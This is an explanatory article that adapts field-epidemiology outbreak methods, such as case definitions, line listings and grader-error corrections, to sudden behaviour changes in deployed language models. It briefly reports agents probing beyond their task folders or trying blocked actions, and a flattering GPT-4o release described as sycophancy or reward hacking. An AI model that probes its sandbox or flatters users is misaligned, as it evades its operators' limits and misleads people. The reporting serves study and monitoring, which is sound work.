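# Outbreak investigation methods for sudden behaviour changes in deployed language models

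## What outbreak investigators do, and where a language model can change

Field epidemiologists investigate an outbreak when more people fall ill in a given place and period than expected. They usually have to work out quickly, from incomplete records, what is causing the illness and how it reaches people, while new patients are still arriving. Their methods come from clinical medicine, laboratory and behavioural science, decision theory and common sense, according to *Defining Field Epidemiology*, part of the field manual of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

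Companies that run large language models, the text-producing programs behind chat assistants and coding tools, now face a similar problem. Suppose users of three assistants from three companies start complaining in the same fortnight that the assistant calls everyone "captain". The habit may have a single source, such as a dataset that all three companies bought, or three unrelated sources that happened to coincide. It may be a year old and have gone unremarked until a screenshot circulated. Or one assistant's answers may be getting into the training data of the other two. The complaints would look alike in all of these cases, but each case would need a different remedy.

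Epidemiologists face this choice all the time and have a routine for it. There seems to be no established equivalent for language models, so most ideas for adapting the routine are still proposals, with a few real episodes to test them on.

### The steps of an investigation

CDC's *Lesson 6*, the chapter on outbreaks in the agency's training course, lists thirteen steps, from preparing for field work to communicating the findings. *Conducting a Field Investigation* (King, Bensyl and colleagues, 2025) refines the traditional list into ten. In both, investigators confirm that there is an outbreak, decide what counts as a case, look for more cases, describe them by time, place and person, form and test hypotheses, act to control the outbreak, and report what they found.

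Investigators confirm an outbreak early because many alarms are false. The CDC defines an outbreak as more cases than expected in a given area or group over a given period. A cluster is a group of cases that seems unusual, often to people who don't know how many to expect. Four adults with cancer in one neighbourhood, for example, may be well within the normal range. Investigators also verify the diagnosis, because a laboratory error alone can produce an apparent increase. For a chatbot, the equivalent checks are whether the behaviour has risen above its baseline, meaning its rate before the suspected change, and whether the complaints concern one behaviour or several similar ones.

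Investigators then write a case definition, the rule for what counts as a case. They use it to search for unreported cases, because the cases that prompted the investigation are often a small and unrepresentative fraction of the total. They record each case as a row in a table called the line listing, with the time of onset, the place and some facts about the patient. For a language model, a row might hold the time of the response, the product and model version, and the prompt.

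CDC uses a 1990 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia, in Louisiana as a teaching example for the next step. The patients were more often black, female and young, and less often smokers, than patients in a typical outbreak of the disease. They did not cluster by home or workplace, and they had no particular connection with the town's cooling towers, a well-known source of the bacterium. This description did not identify the source, but it made the cooling towers less likely. The investigators then ran a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have the illness with those of people who do not. They found that 25 of 27 patients had shopped at one grocery store, compared with 28 of 54 people without the disease. They then asked how long people had spent in the store and where in it they had gone, and the answers led them to a machine that sprayed mist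 over the fruit and vegetables. The laboratory found the outbreak's subtype of the bacterium in the machine's water.

About half of the healthy people had shopped there too. An exposure can cause an outbreak even when many exposed people stay well, and a bad model update may likewise reach many users who never notice anything odd.

Sometimes the comparison turns up nothing, and investigators need new hypotheses. In an Ohio outbreak of salmonella, the first case-control study failed to implicate any food. The investigators noticed that every affected household, but only 41% of the comparison households, included someone aged 15 to 35. They ran a second study with questions about drug use, which pointed to marijuana, and the laboratory then found the outbreak strain in it. The first study failed because it had not covered marijuana. Similarly, an investigator who asks only about model updates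 will not find a fault in the servers.

The steps don't have to follow their numbered order strictly. CDC advises introducing control measures as early as possible, even before the investigation starts if a suitable measure is available. A company follows this advice when it reverts last night's update on suspicion. Investigators then continue surveillance to check that new cases stop.

### Five patterns behind the same complaint

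Epidemiologists classify outbreaks by how the cause reaches people, and three of their categories apply fairly directly to language models. All three use the idea of an exposure, which is anything that might have caused the cases.

In a point-source outbreak, one exposure begins at a definite time and lasts a short time. Crab cakes at a church fundraiser in Maryland caused a salmonella outbreak of this kind in 2003. Cases rise steeply and then tail off, all within one incubation period, the time from exposure to symptoms. The equivalent for a language model would be a faulty release that the company withdraws the same afternoon.

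A continuing common source keeps producing cases until someone removes it. CDC gives the example of contaminated peanut butter that made people ill across the United States in 2008 and 2009. People kept eating it for months, and the curve of cases rose gradually and levelled off from mid-October to mid-December. A badly worded line in an assistant's standing instructions would likewise keep producing cases until somebody edited it.

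In propagated spread, existing cases cause new ones. The standard example is measles, and CDC uses a measles outbreak in Aberdeen, South Dakota, from October 1970 to January 1971 as an illustration. In theory, the epidemic curve shows progressively taller peaks, one incubation period apart. One language model's outputs can end up in another model's training data, and the second model may then pick up the first one's behaviours.

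Investigators of food poisoning rarely need to consider shared ancestry, but it is always a possible explanation when several language models behave the same way. Models share ancestry if they were trained on overlapping text, built from the same base model, or distilled from the same teacher, which means that developers trained them on the outputs of the same stronger model. These older causes can produce the same behaviour in several models without any transmission between them or recent exposure to a common source, just as two cousins can inherit the same disorder.

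The remaining possibility is independent convergence, where the same behaviour arises separately in several models without a shared source. For example, three companies that each reward friendly answers might each end up with an assistant that flatters people, with no link between them for an investigator to find. The CDC similarly warns that some clusters turn out to be sporadic, unrelated cases of the same disease.

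Reverting an update removes a behaviour if the update was its point source, much as a recall stops an outbreak caused by contaminated peanut butter. It won't remove a habit that came from the base model, just as a recall does nothing for an inherited disorder. The two patterns can also combine. Two models might inherit the same weakness from a common base and show it only when two companies, months apart, write instructions that happen to bring it out. The behaviour would then have one old source, the base model, and two recent ones, the companies' instructions.

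### The layers of a deployed model

What users call "the model" is really a stack of components, and a change in any of them can alter the answers.

In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers teach it how to behave, using example answers and rewards for the kinds of answer they prefer. The two stages produce a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A snapshot gets no further pretraining while it is in service. If a habit appears overnight and the company has not swapped the snapshot, the explanation must involve a part of the system other than the weights, or a change in what users are typing.

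Post-training can also produce changes that nobody notices for months. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to one of the many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the first clue to the cause was a "nerdy" personality that users could select until March 2026. OpenAI wrote that the habit "crept in subtly", unlike ordinary bugs, which show up as a bad test score or a spike in a training measurement and lead back to a specific change.

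The system prompt is text that the company places ahead of every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. Editing it takes minutes and doesn't change the weights. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, published a line from the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which forbids talk of goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless they are plainly relevant to the request. So training had produced the goblin habit, and an instruction was suppressing it. Ethan Mollick, whose post Engadget reproduced, inferred that without the instruction the model would mention goblins a lot. Anyone who sampled only Codex after the instruction was added would probably have underestimated how strong the trained habit was.

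The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The system prompt is technically part of what the harness supplies, but it deserves its own entry because it is a single piece of text that an investigator can compare with last week's version. Other harness changes can be harder to spot. For instance, a new memory feature might feed old conversations into new ones, and users would see the assistant's character change even though its weights and system prompt had stayed the same.

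The last layer that can change is the serving hardware and routing, meaning the machines that run the model, the software that prepares it for them, and the rules that send each request to a particular machine. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported worse answers. InfoQ (2025) reported that three distinct bugs at this layer were the cause, one of them a routing error. In the postmortem that Willison (2025) excerpted, Anthropic attributed the reported problems to infrastructure bugs alone. On 12 September, the company added to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second issue had also affected the older Claude model Opus 3, a detail that matters to anyone tracing a source.

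Both episodes affected more than one model version. The goblins spread through training, and the Claude fault through the infrastructure that served the models. When the same oddity appears in several versions, shared training is an obvious explanation, but shared serving infrastructure can also cause it.

### Person, place and time for a model

Epidemiologists describe every outbreak by time, place and person, then look for an exposure that fits that pattern, allowing for the incubation period. Here is a proposed translation of those terms for language models.

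| Term | In disease | In a deployed model | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The patient, with age, sex, health and habits | The user and the request, or an agent at work; pretraining and post-training act as the inheritance | Weak: one snapshot answers everybody, so cases are not separate individuals |
| Place | Home, workplace, ward, or site of exposure | Product, harness, cloud platform, group of servers, route | Fairly good, though users can rarely tell which machine answered |
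| Time | Date or hour when symptoms began | Time of the first affected response, set beside the dates of changes at every layer | Good with company logs, poor with public complaints |
| Exposure | A food, a water supply, contact with a sick person | A body of training data, a new snapshot, an edited system prompt, a new tool or memory feature, a hardware or routing fault | Mixed: a change that reaches everyone at once leaves no unexposed group |
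| Incubation period | Time from exposure to symptoms, with a known range for known diseases | Time from the change to the first affected response: almost nothing for a system prompt, months for training data | Weak: no reference range exists, and the delay depends on the layer |

Comparing cases by place can help investigators trace a change in a language model's behaviour, provided they choose the right kind of place. CDC notes that a map of where patients may have been exposed is often more informative than a map of where they live. In a New Jersey nursing home, pneumonia was more common in the north wing than in the south, and the two south-wing residents who fell ill spent much of their time in the north wing. With a language model, the exposure happens on the server that handles the request, so a user's country, or even the product they used, may be no more useful than a patient's home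 address. If a few cases come from an apparently unaffected product, affected servers may have handled those requests.

The incubation period is harder to apply to language models. Hepatitis A takes between 15 and 50 days to produce symptoms, so an investigator with a curve of cases can count backwards to a likely window of exposure. Nobody has a comparable figure for how long a stray reward in post-training takes to produce odd responses. A second delay follows, between the first odd response and the first time someone remarks on it, and this could be the longer delay for a habit as harmless as mentioning a little goblin.

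"Person" fits worst, because a thousand conversations, unlike a thousand patients, may all come from a single model snapshot. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) treats each AI agent (a model that acts towards a goal with the help of tools) as a person and the underlying model as that person's genes. The paper gives some evidence that this distinction is useful. When two agents with the same underlying model worked on the same data-analysis task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Even so, the agents in a pair share every defect in the weights, which is more than siblings share, so statistical methods that assume independent patients will overstate how much a large number of conversations proves.

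### Who has already borrowed from epidemiology

Jiang and Colditz, who work in public health at Washington University in St. Louis, used a cohort study, in which researchers follow a defined group over time and record both what its members do and what happens to them. They based the design on the Nurses' Health Study, a long-running study of American nurses that helped connect smoking with disease. They enrolled 200 agents, spread over nine underlying models, and gave each the same 18 tasks. They defined "curiosity" as opening a file in the task folder that the task did not require, and "probing" as going further, for example by looking outside the folder or trying something that the environment blocked. After adjustment for model, task and how far into the task the agent was, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high once an agent had been curious earlier in the same task. The 95% confidence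 interval ran from 1.08 to 3.55, so the association could be very small or large, and Jiang and Colditz do not claim that curiosity causes probing.

An outbreak investigator starts with events and has to reconstruct the population they came from, whereas a cohort researcher starts with a population and waits for events. Jiang and Colditz point out that incident reports without a defined population at risk yield neither rates nor valid comparisons, which applies to both kinds of study.

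Other papers borrow different parts of epidemiology. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies disease-surveillance methods to counts of AI incidents, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adopts standardised case definitions. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead treats people as the patients and AI as one of the influences on their health.

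*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a method borrowed from epidemiology for professional work in which a doctor, lender or lawyer asks an AI system for advice and can overrule it. The proposal first appeared in December 2025, and the journal *AI & Society* accepted a much revised version in July 2026. Software condenses each exchange into eight fields. Three record what the expert asked, what the system recommended and the reasons it gave. A fourth grades how serious the harm would be if the recommendation were wrong. Two more score how well the recommendation fits the applicable policy and how well the evidence supports the reasons. The last two record whether the expert overrode the advice and what the expert replaced it with. In the paper's hypothetical example, a system rejects a mortgage application because the applicant has a short employment history. The rejection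 fits the lender's policy but scores low on evidence, since employment history predicts default poorly once income stability is taken into account, and the loan officer overrides it.

A second language model, the judge, does the scoring. Tempest-Walters claims that such a judge can score reliably under tight conditions, that the scores can alert experts and show institutions where advice tends to go wrong, and that researchers could later test whether the scores track real outcomes. John Snow traced cholera to contaminated water without knowing about the bacterium, and Tempest-Walters argues that institutions might similarly act on patterns in a model's outputs without understanding its internals. The early version presented this as a fundamental shift in how institutions govern AI. The more careful revision calls the framework "analogous to epidemiology rather than a form of it", chiefly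 because the judge is the same kind of system as the model it scores.

There is little evidence so far. Tempest-Walters took 19 fictional rheumatology patients from a published study, each with treatment plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score all 57 plans twice. The two rounds agreed exactly on 84% of the policy scores and 81% of the evidence scores. That is decent repeatability, but consistent scores can still be wrong. The specialists scored lower on evidence than GPT-4, which Tempest-Walters attributes to the judge crediting only evidence in the guideline it was given. An outbreak investigator would worry about the same weakness over time because, as Tempest-Walters acknowledges, a change in policy can make the scores drift when the AI model has not changed.

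The framework is meant to show which kinds of advice tend to be poor, so that an expert checks similar advice more closely. It is not meant to trace a source, however accurate the scoring. Its rolling check on the scores flags shifts that might come from the model or from a new policy, and an outbreak investigation would begin by finding out which. None of the eight fields records the snapshot, the system prompt, the harness version or the server. An institution that added those and the time of each exchange would have something close to a line listing. Because the software records routine exchanges as well as bad ones, the institution would also have the denominator, the total number of exchanges among which the cases occurred.

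## Deciding what counts as a case

Before investigators can fill in a line listing, they need a rule for which incidents belong in it. According to CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions*, the rule should specify clinical features and limits on person, place and time. For example, it might cover any student at a particular high school whose fever and cough began between 4 and 24 January 2023. The features should be objective, such as three or more loose bowel movements in a day, and investigators have to apply them the same way to everyone.

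Changing the case definition can change who counts as a case even when the total stays the same. In 1989 doctors encountered a new illness that combined severe muscle pain with a surplus of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Health officials first required at least 2,000 of these cells per cubic millimetre of blood and no other known cause. They later lowered the threshold to 1,000 but added a requirement for muscle pain severe enough to interfere with daily life. In a CDC training exercise, students classify seven patients under both definitions. Each definition yields four cases, but the later one excludes a patient with 2,064 cells and milder pain and adds a patient with 1,670 cells and disabling pain.

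Diagnoses are often uncertain early on, so investigators grade cases by the strength of the evidence. For meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis, the Pan American Health Organization counts a sudden fever with a sign such as a stiff neck as a suspected case. The case becomes probable if the patient's spinal fluid is cloudy, or if an epidemic is under way and the patient is linked to a confirmed case. Only a laboratory result confirms it. Investigators don't always test everybody. When diarrhoea breaks out on a cruise ship, American investigators usually test a few passengers and presume that the others with matching symptoms have the same infection.

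CDC suggests including all three grades of case while the extent of an outbreak is unclear, then dropping the less certain grades before testing a hypothesis, because false cases can produce a misleading result. With a new disease, investigators may start with a narrow definition instead. The first definitions of AIDS and SARS were fairly strict, to ensure that people who met them really had the disease. Laboratory tests later made it possible to include milder cases.

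### A definition for an invented habit

Suppose that the company behind Alder, an invented assistant, gets complaints in early March that Alder calls people "captain". It might adopt this working definition:

*A case is a response from the Alder app or programming interface, produced by any snapshot in service between 1 February and 31 March, that addresses the user as "captain" at least once.*

The company would exclude a response if the user had asked for nautical talk or a role-play in that conversation, had given "captain" as a rank, or had asked Alder to quote or translate a supplied text containing the word. It could then grade the remaining cases as follows.

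| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Suspected | A user's report, a screenshot or a flag from an automatic grader, in which the response appears to meet the definition |
| Probable | The whole conversation, with any custom instructions the user wrote, after a person has checked it against the exclusions |
| Confirmed | The company's own log of the response, showing the snapshot and everything the model received, including the system prompt and stored memories |

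A case can be graded "confirmed" without anyone reproducing the response. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so if a prompt produces "captain" once in fifty attempts, a single repeat will miss it 98% of the time. People outside the company have no logs, so they would have to leave most of their cases at "probable", as with the untested passengers on the cruise ship.

"Addresses the user as captain" is a better criterion than "is overfamiliar", because two readers will nearly always agree on it. Agreement is harder when the criterion calls for judgement. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated whether responses to distressed users were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently look for defects in 80 test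 conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The two agreed on 90% of the conversations, but one found 15 defects and the other 9, with only 8 in common. A company can check its draft definition the same way before it counts any cases. A word list, like the one in OpenAI's goblin investigation, avoids such disagreements, but it will also count irrelevant uses of a word, such as "captain" in a sea story.

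### Keeping the suspected cause out

CDC describes a common mistake in which investigators include a suspected risk factor in the case definition. For example, they suspect that people who worked in the west wing of a building were at greater risk, so they define a case as illness among people who worked there. Every case then comes from the west wing, whatever the cause. The definition should cover the whole building so that investigators can then compare the wings.

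Alder's company might suspect a snapshot it released on 3 March. If it counted only responses from that snapshot, it could not find out whether the old one had already been producing "captain". The definition above therefore covers every snapshot in service and starts a month before the release, and the line listing records which snapshot produced each response.

Exclusions can build an assumption about the cause into the case definition. The exclusion covers only requests made in the same conversation. It does not cover users whose stored memories mention ships, although Alder might be playing along with them, because a faulty memory feature could be carrying an old pirate game into new conversations. Excluding those users would remove the cases that could reveal the fault.

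### Responses, conversations, users or versions

Under this definition, each case is a response. The company could instead count conversations, users or snapshots, which would change the rate. These invented figures describe one week of Alder's traffic.

| Unit | Total | Affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Conversation | 20,000 | 40 | 0.2% |
| User | 5,000 | 30 | 0.6% |
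| Snapshot | 4 | 2 | 50% |

All four rates are correct. The rate per response measures how often the model does it, while the rate per user measures what share of users encounter it. The count of snapshots is a poor measure of frequency but may help trace ancestry if the two affected snapshots came from the same base model. Last month's rate per user can't be meaningfully compared with this month's rate per response. Even comparing rates per user across months can mislead, because if people begin to have longer chats, more of them will see at least one "captain" although Alder behaves exactly as before.

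OpenAI's published estimates show the same effect in real traffic. The company found possible signs of psychosis or mania in around 0.07% of the users active in a given week, but in only 0.01% of messages. Both figures can be correct, despite differing by a factor of seven, because one counts users and the other counts messages.

The unit also has to be large enough to contain the evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe a conversation in which a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. An investigator cannot tell from the agent's last reply alone whether it made a mistake, because that depends on what was already in the cart. The natural unit for this kind of fault is therefore the conversation.

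### What an imperfect grader does to the count

Reading 100,000 responses by hand is rarely practical, so companies often use an automatic grader, which may be another language model. The grader's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

Suppose Alder's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 90 of the week's 100 true cases, but it also wrongly flags 999 (1%) of the 99,900 other responses. The company has 1,089 flags, of which only about 8% are correct, and the apparent rate is 1.1% instead of the true 0.1%. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its mental health estimates, explaining that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

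The false flags also make changes harder to spot. If cases of the habit doubled to 200, the number of flags would rise by only about 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178, and someone watching a chart of flags might well miss the increase.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. It starts from the two ways in which a response can get a flag:

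flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Alder, the corrected rate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 ÷ 0.89, which is 0.1%. The correction recovers the number of cases but doesn't show which flags are true cases.

The correction is exact here because the example assumes the company knows the grader's error rates exactly. If the company believes the specificity is 99% but it is really 98.9%, the grader will produce about 100 more false flags than expected, and the corrected rate will be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the corrected rate will be slightly below zero.

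The company has to estimate both error rates from a human-labelled sample. If the sample contained 1,000 clean responses and the grader wrongly flagged ten of them, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% confidence interval from zero to about seven times the true rate. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the labelled sample, so grading another million responses would barely narrow the interval.

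Epidemiologists faced this problem in April 2020, when researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the researchers estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the raw results. The test had correctly given negative results for 399 of 401 samples known to lack the antibodies, so most or even all of the 50 positives could have been false. Their 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 1.8%.

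The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, meaning the grader is hardly better than guessing (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). It also assumes that the error rates in the labelled sample hold everywhere else. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, with a grader that decided whether the two comments in each pair were similar. The labelled sample contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates carried over, which they call plausible but untested. The equivalent assumption is riskier in an outbreak investigation, because an update could change Alder's style in a way that causes more false flags, and this would look just like a rise in cases. The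 company should therefore label responses from before and after the update separately.

For a rare behaviour, it is usually easier to have people read the flagged responses. Alder's staff could read all 1,089, keep the 90 real cases and divide by the 90% sensitivity to recover the true total of 100. If the readers are careful, this calculation doesn't depend on the grader's specificity. Sensitivity is still hard to measure, because the ten missed cases are among 98,911 unflagged responses. The company could estimate it by running the grader on cases found in other ways, such as from users' screenshots, although the cases that people notice may also be the easy ones for a grader.

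No correction helps if the grader flags nothing, because the formula then returns zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the coffee agent's automatic quality gate failed none, while human review of the same batch confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language model that graded the conversations had often detected the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the confirmation step, but its scoring sheet had no category for them, so 113 went under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores anyway, and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the failure more to how the grading system was set up than to the model's ability to detect faults. An investigator who inherits a dashboard showing zero cases should find out what it would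 count as a case.

### How far a definition can move a rate

In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander estimates the yearly rate of "AI psychosis", in which people seem to lose touch with reality after talking to chatbots too much. His estimate is about 1 in 10,000 people on a loose definition and 1 in 100,000 on a strict one.

Both figures come from one survey of the blog's readers, who agreed to take part without knowing the subject. Alexander asked 4,156 people whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Alexander assumed that each answer covered 150 people on average, or 623,400 in all. The respondents reported 77 cases, about 1 in 8,000, which Alexander rounded to 1 in 10,000. Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so Alexander treated this as a yearly rate.

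To check the method, Alexander also asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers gave rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is good evidence that the denominator is about right, but weaker evidence about the cases, since people know their friends' names much better than their friends' mental health.

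The strict figure depends on how respondents described the people they had in mind. Of 66 descriptions clear enough to classify, Alexander set aside 6 that did not sound like psychosis. Of the 60 people left, 19 already had a psychotic illness, and another 19 had some other risk factor, such as drug use. A further 16 had picked up strange ideas but were otherwise mostly normal. The remaining 6 had no known risk factor and now seemed fully psychotic. They made up a tenth of the 60, so Alexander divided the loose rate by ten. Excluding only the people with an earlier psychotic illness would have given a rate of roughly 1 in 12,000.

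The strict rate thus rests on six second-hand descriptions, and "no known risk factor" means only that the respondent did not mention one. Alexander offers the numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates because there are no others, and they seem reasonable as such. We can't conclude from them that chatbots cause psychosis, because the term "AI psychosis" already includes the suspected cause. OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania regardless of cause, which is one reason its weekly figure of 0.07% of users is several times higher than Alexander's yearly figure.

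### Standard reports for single cases

When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of its model GPT-4o in April 2025, different people called the problem sycophancy, reward hacking, over-optimisation or an alignment failure. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) argues that the field needs a common way to describe such episodes, and adapts one from the case report that doctors write about a single patient.

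An M-CARE report has 13 sections. The first five cover the model and its instructions, what prompted the report, what happened, how the observer got the data, and the model's history. The report then gives the findings, a proposed diagnosis, alternative explanations, and an assessment of the trained model, its instructions, the fit between the two, and the context. It ends with possible treatments, the model's own account of its behaviour, a prognosis, and a plan for follow-up. Each report also has an evidence level, from 1 for anecdotes and self-reports to 4 for a controlled experiment that another research group has repeated.

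Jeong has written up 20 cases, of which eight come from experiments, four from published sources and eight from field observations. Only one case reaches level 3, and none reaches level 4. In the level 3 case, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each could cooperate with the other or betray it. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds without special instructions and in about 20% when told to play competitively, over ten matches in each condition.

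All eight field cases come from one agent, Hazel_OC, which posted reports about its own behaviour on the social platform Moltbook. For example, it reported that it received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days, asked no clarifying questions, and got 54% right. Jeong derives a separate condition from each of several of these reports, but acknowledges that four of them may be aspects of one agent's behaviour. One research group documented all 20 cases, and Jeong calls the resulting five categories a working hypothesis.

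Jeong's report format could be useful in an outbreak because observers must record the model version, the instructions and the source of the evidence. The categories are less suitable as case definitions because they sort cases by mechanism, such as whether the behaviour comes from training or from instructions, and that is usually what investigators are trying to find out. Investigators would do better to start from the section on what prompted the report, which Jeong wants to be purely descriptive.

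### Drawing the target after the shots

Jeong's categories come from the same 20 cases they classify, so the fit between them proves little. Statisticians call the mistake of relying on such a fit the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a story about a man who shoots at a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of holes and claims to be a marksman.

An investigator who narrows a case definition to fit the first complaints can easily mistake a chance cluster for a real pattern. Suppose several of the first complaints about Alder came from people planning holidays on a Sunday. The investigator might narrow the definition to Sunday travel questions, find a very high rate there and start looking for a fault in the travel feature. But if the company sorts its traffic into 50 topics and seven days of the week, it has 350 slices. Even if the 100 cases fell at random over slices of equal size,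 one slice would probably contain three or more, at least ten times the average. Someone who collects transcripts of "spiral personas", chatbot characters given to mystical talk about spirals, runs the same risk by adding each new feature found in the transcripts to the definition.

Epidemiologists who study cancer clusters know that the choice of area can create or obscure a cluster. A US statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 280g–17. Designation and investigation of potential cancer clusters*, calls for boundaries that do neither. Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh notes that a cluster may be due to chance, so it can only suggest a hypothesis, which investigators have to test outside the community where they found the cluster. Laboratory researchers need to test their findings in the same way. An article from McGill University describes a pattern of small molecules in the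 blood that looked like the signature of a particular cancer but turned out to be spurious.

Alder could fix this by writing the definition down, dating it and applying it to responses that nobody had looked at when writing it. These could be next week's responses or a random half of the logs, set aside at the start. The complaints that suggested the definition can stay in the line listing but should not count towards the test. If Alder has already withdrawn the suspect snapshot, it can't use next week's responses and will need either the untouched logs or a preserved copy of the snapshot to run new prompts on.

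## Checking that the behaviour really changed

Suppose Alder's company applies its definition and counts twice as many cases in March as in February. The model may still be the same. The company may have switched graders or rewritten its test prompts, or new users may be asking for different things. Any of these can produce a false outbreak, a rise in recorded cases without a change in the product. Investigators should rule them out first, because the checks take little effort and can save them from searching for the cause of a change that did not happen.

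Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, show how much details about the user can alter the answers of a single, unchanged model. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 50 times to name the best music album ever. At the lowest randomness setting they used, it named Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of runs. When the prompt also gave the user's nationality as American, it named the Beatles' *Abbey Road* in 64%. Stating an older age had a similar effect, with the most common answer switching somewhere between 60 and 70. If a chatbot gained many older users who mentioned their age, its most common answer would appear to change.

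A change in the scoring rule can also look like a change in behaviour. In another of their experiments, the model had to classify a borrower under rules that made "medium risk" the right answer. One prompt asked for the classification first and then the explanation, and in some responses the model opened with "High risk" and corrected itself a few lines later. A grader that reads only the first line marks those responses wrong, while one that reads to the end marks every response right. If a company switched from the first grader to the second, its measured error rate on this prompt would fall to zero.

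To check whether the grader changed, investigators can run the current grader over stored responses from before the rise. To check whether the user population changed, they can send the old prompts to the current product. If the same grader finds more "captains" in the new responses to those prompts than in the old ones, the product itself has probably changed.

### The dispute over GPT-4's decline

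In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this by comparing the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the same tasks. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the most striking result: GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers as prime in March but only 2.4% in June.

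Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March snapshot nearly always called them prime and the June snapshot nearly always called them composite. In their view, GPT-4 had changed its default answer and had never been able to do the task.

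Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is still a large drop, though smaller than in the original version. The breakdown of the answers is more informative than the overall accuracy.

| Numbers tested | Correct in March | Correct in June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |

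The June snapshot called almost everything composite, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. But the March snapshot got 70% of the composites right, which doesn't fit their claim that it was merely guessing "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the difference, because the March snapshot could apparently recognise those with small factors. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor.

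The code test had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues set 50 easy programming problems, told the models to return only code, and sent each answer straight to an automatic judge. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52% to 10%. The June snapshot had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text and scored the same answers again, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70% instead of falling.

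GPT-4's behaviour had changed, however. The prime-number prompt told the model to think step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. They distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt), and found no evidence that capability had declined. An outbreak investigator usually cares about behaviour, so this would count as a real change. But an investigator who described it as "GPT-4 has become bad at maths" rather than "GPT-4 has stopped following instructions about format" would probably look for the cause in the wrong place.

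Chen and colleagues also ran each snapshot twice to measure random variation, a check worth copying. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to 1,506 opinion-poll questions between March and June. Answers differed between the two runs of the same snapshot on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so random variation explains only a small part of the 27%.

### One endpoint, two months apart

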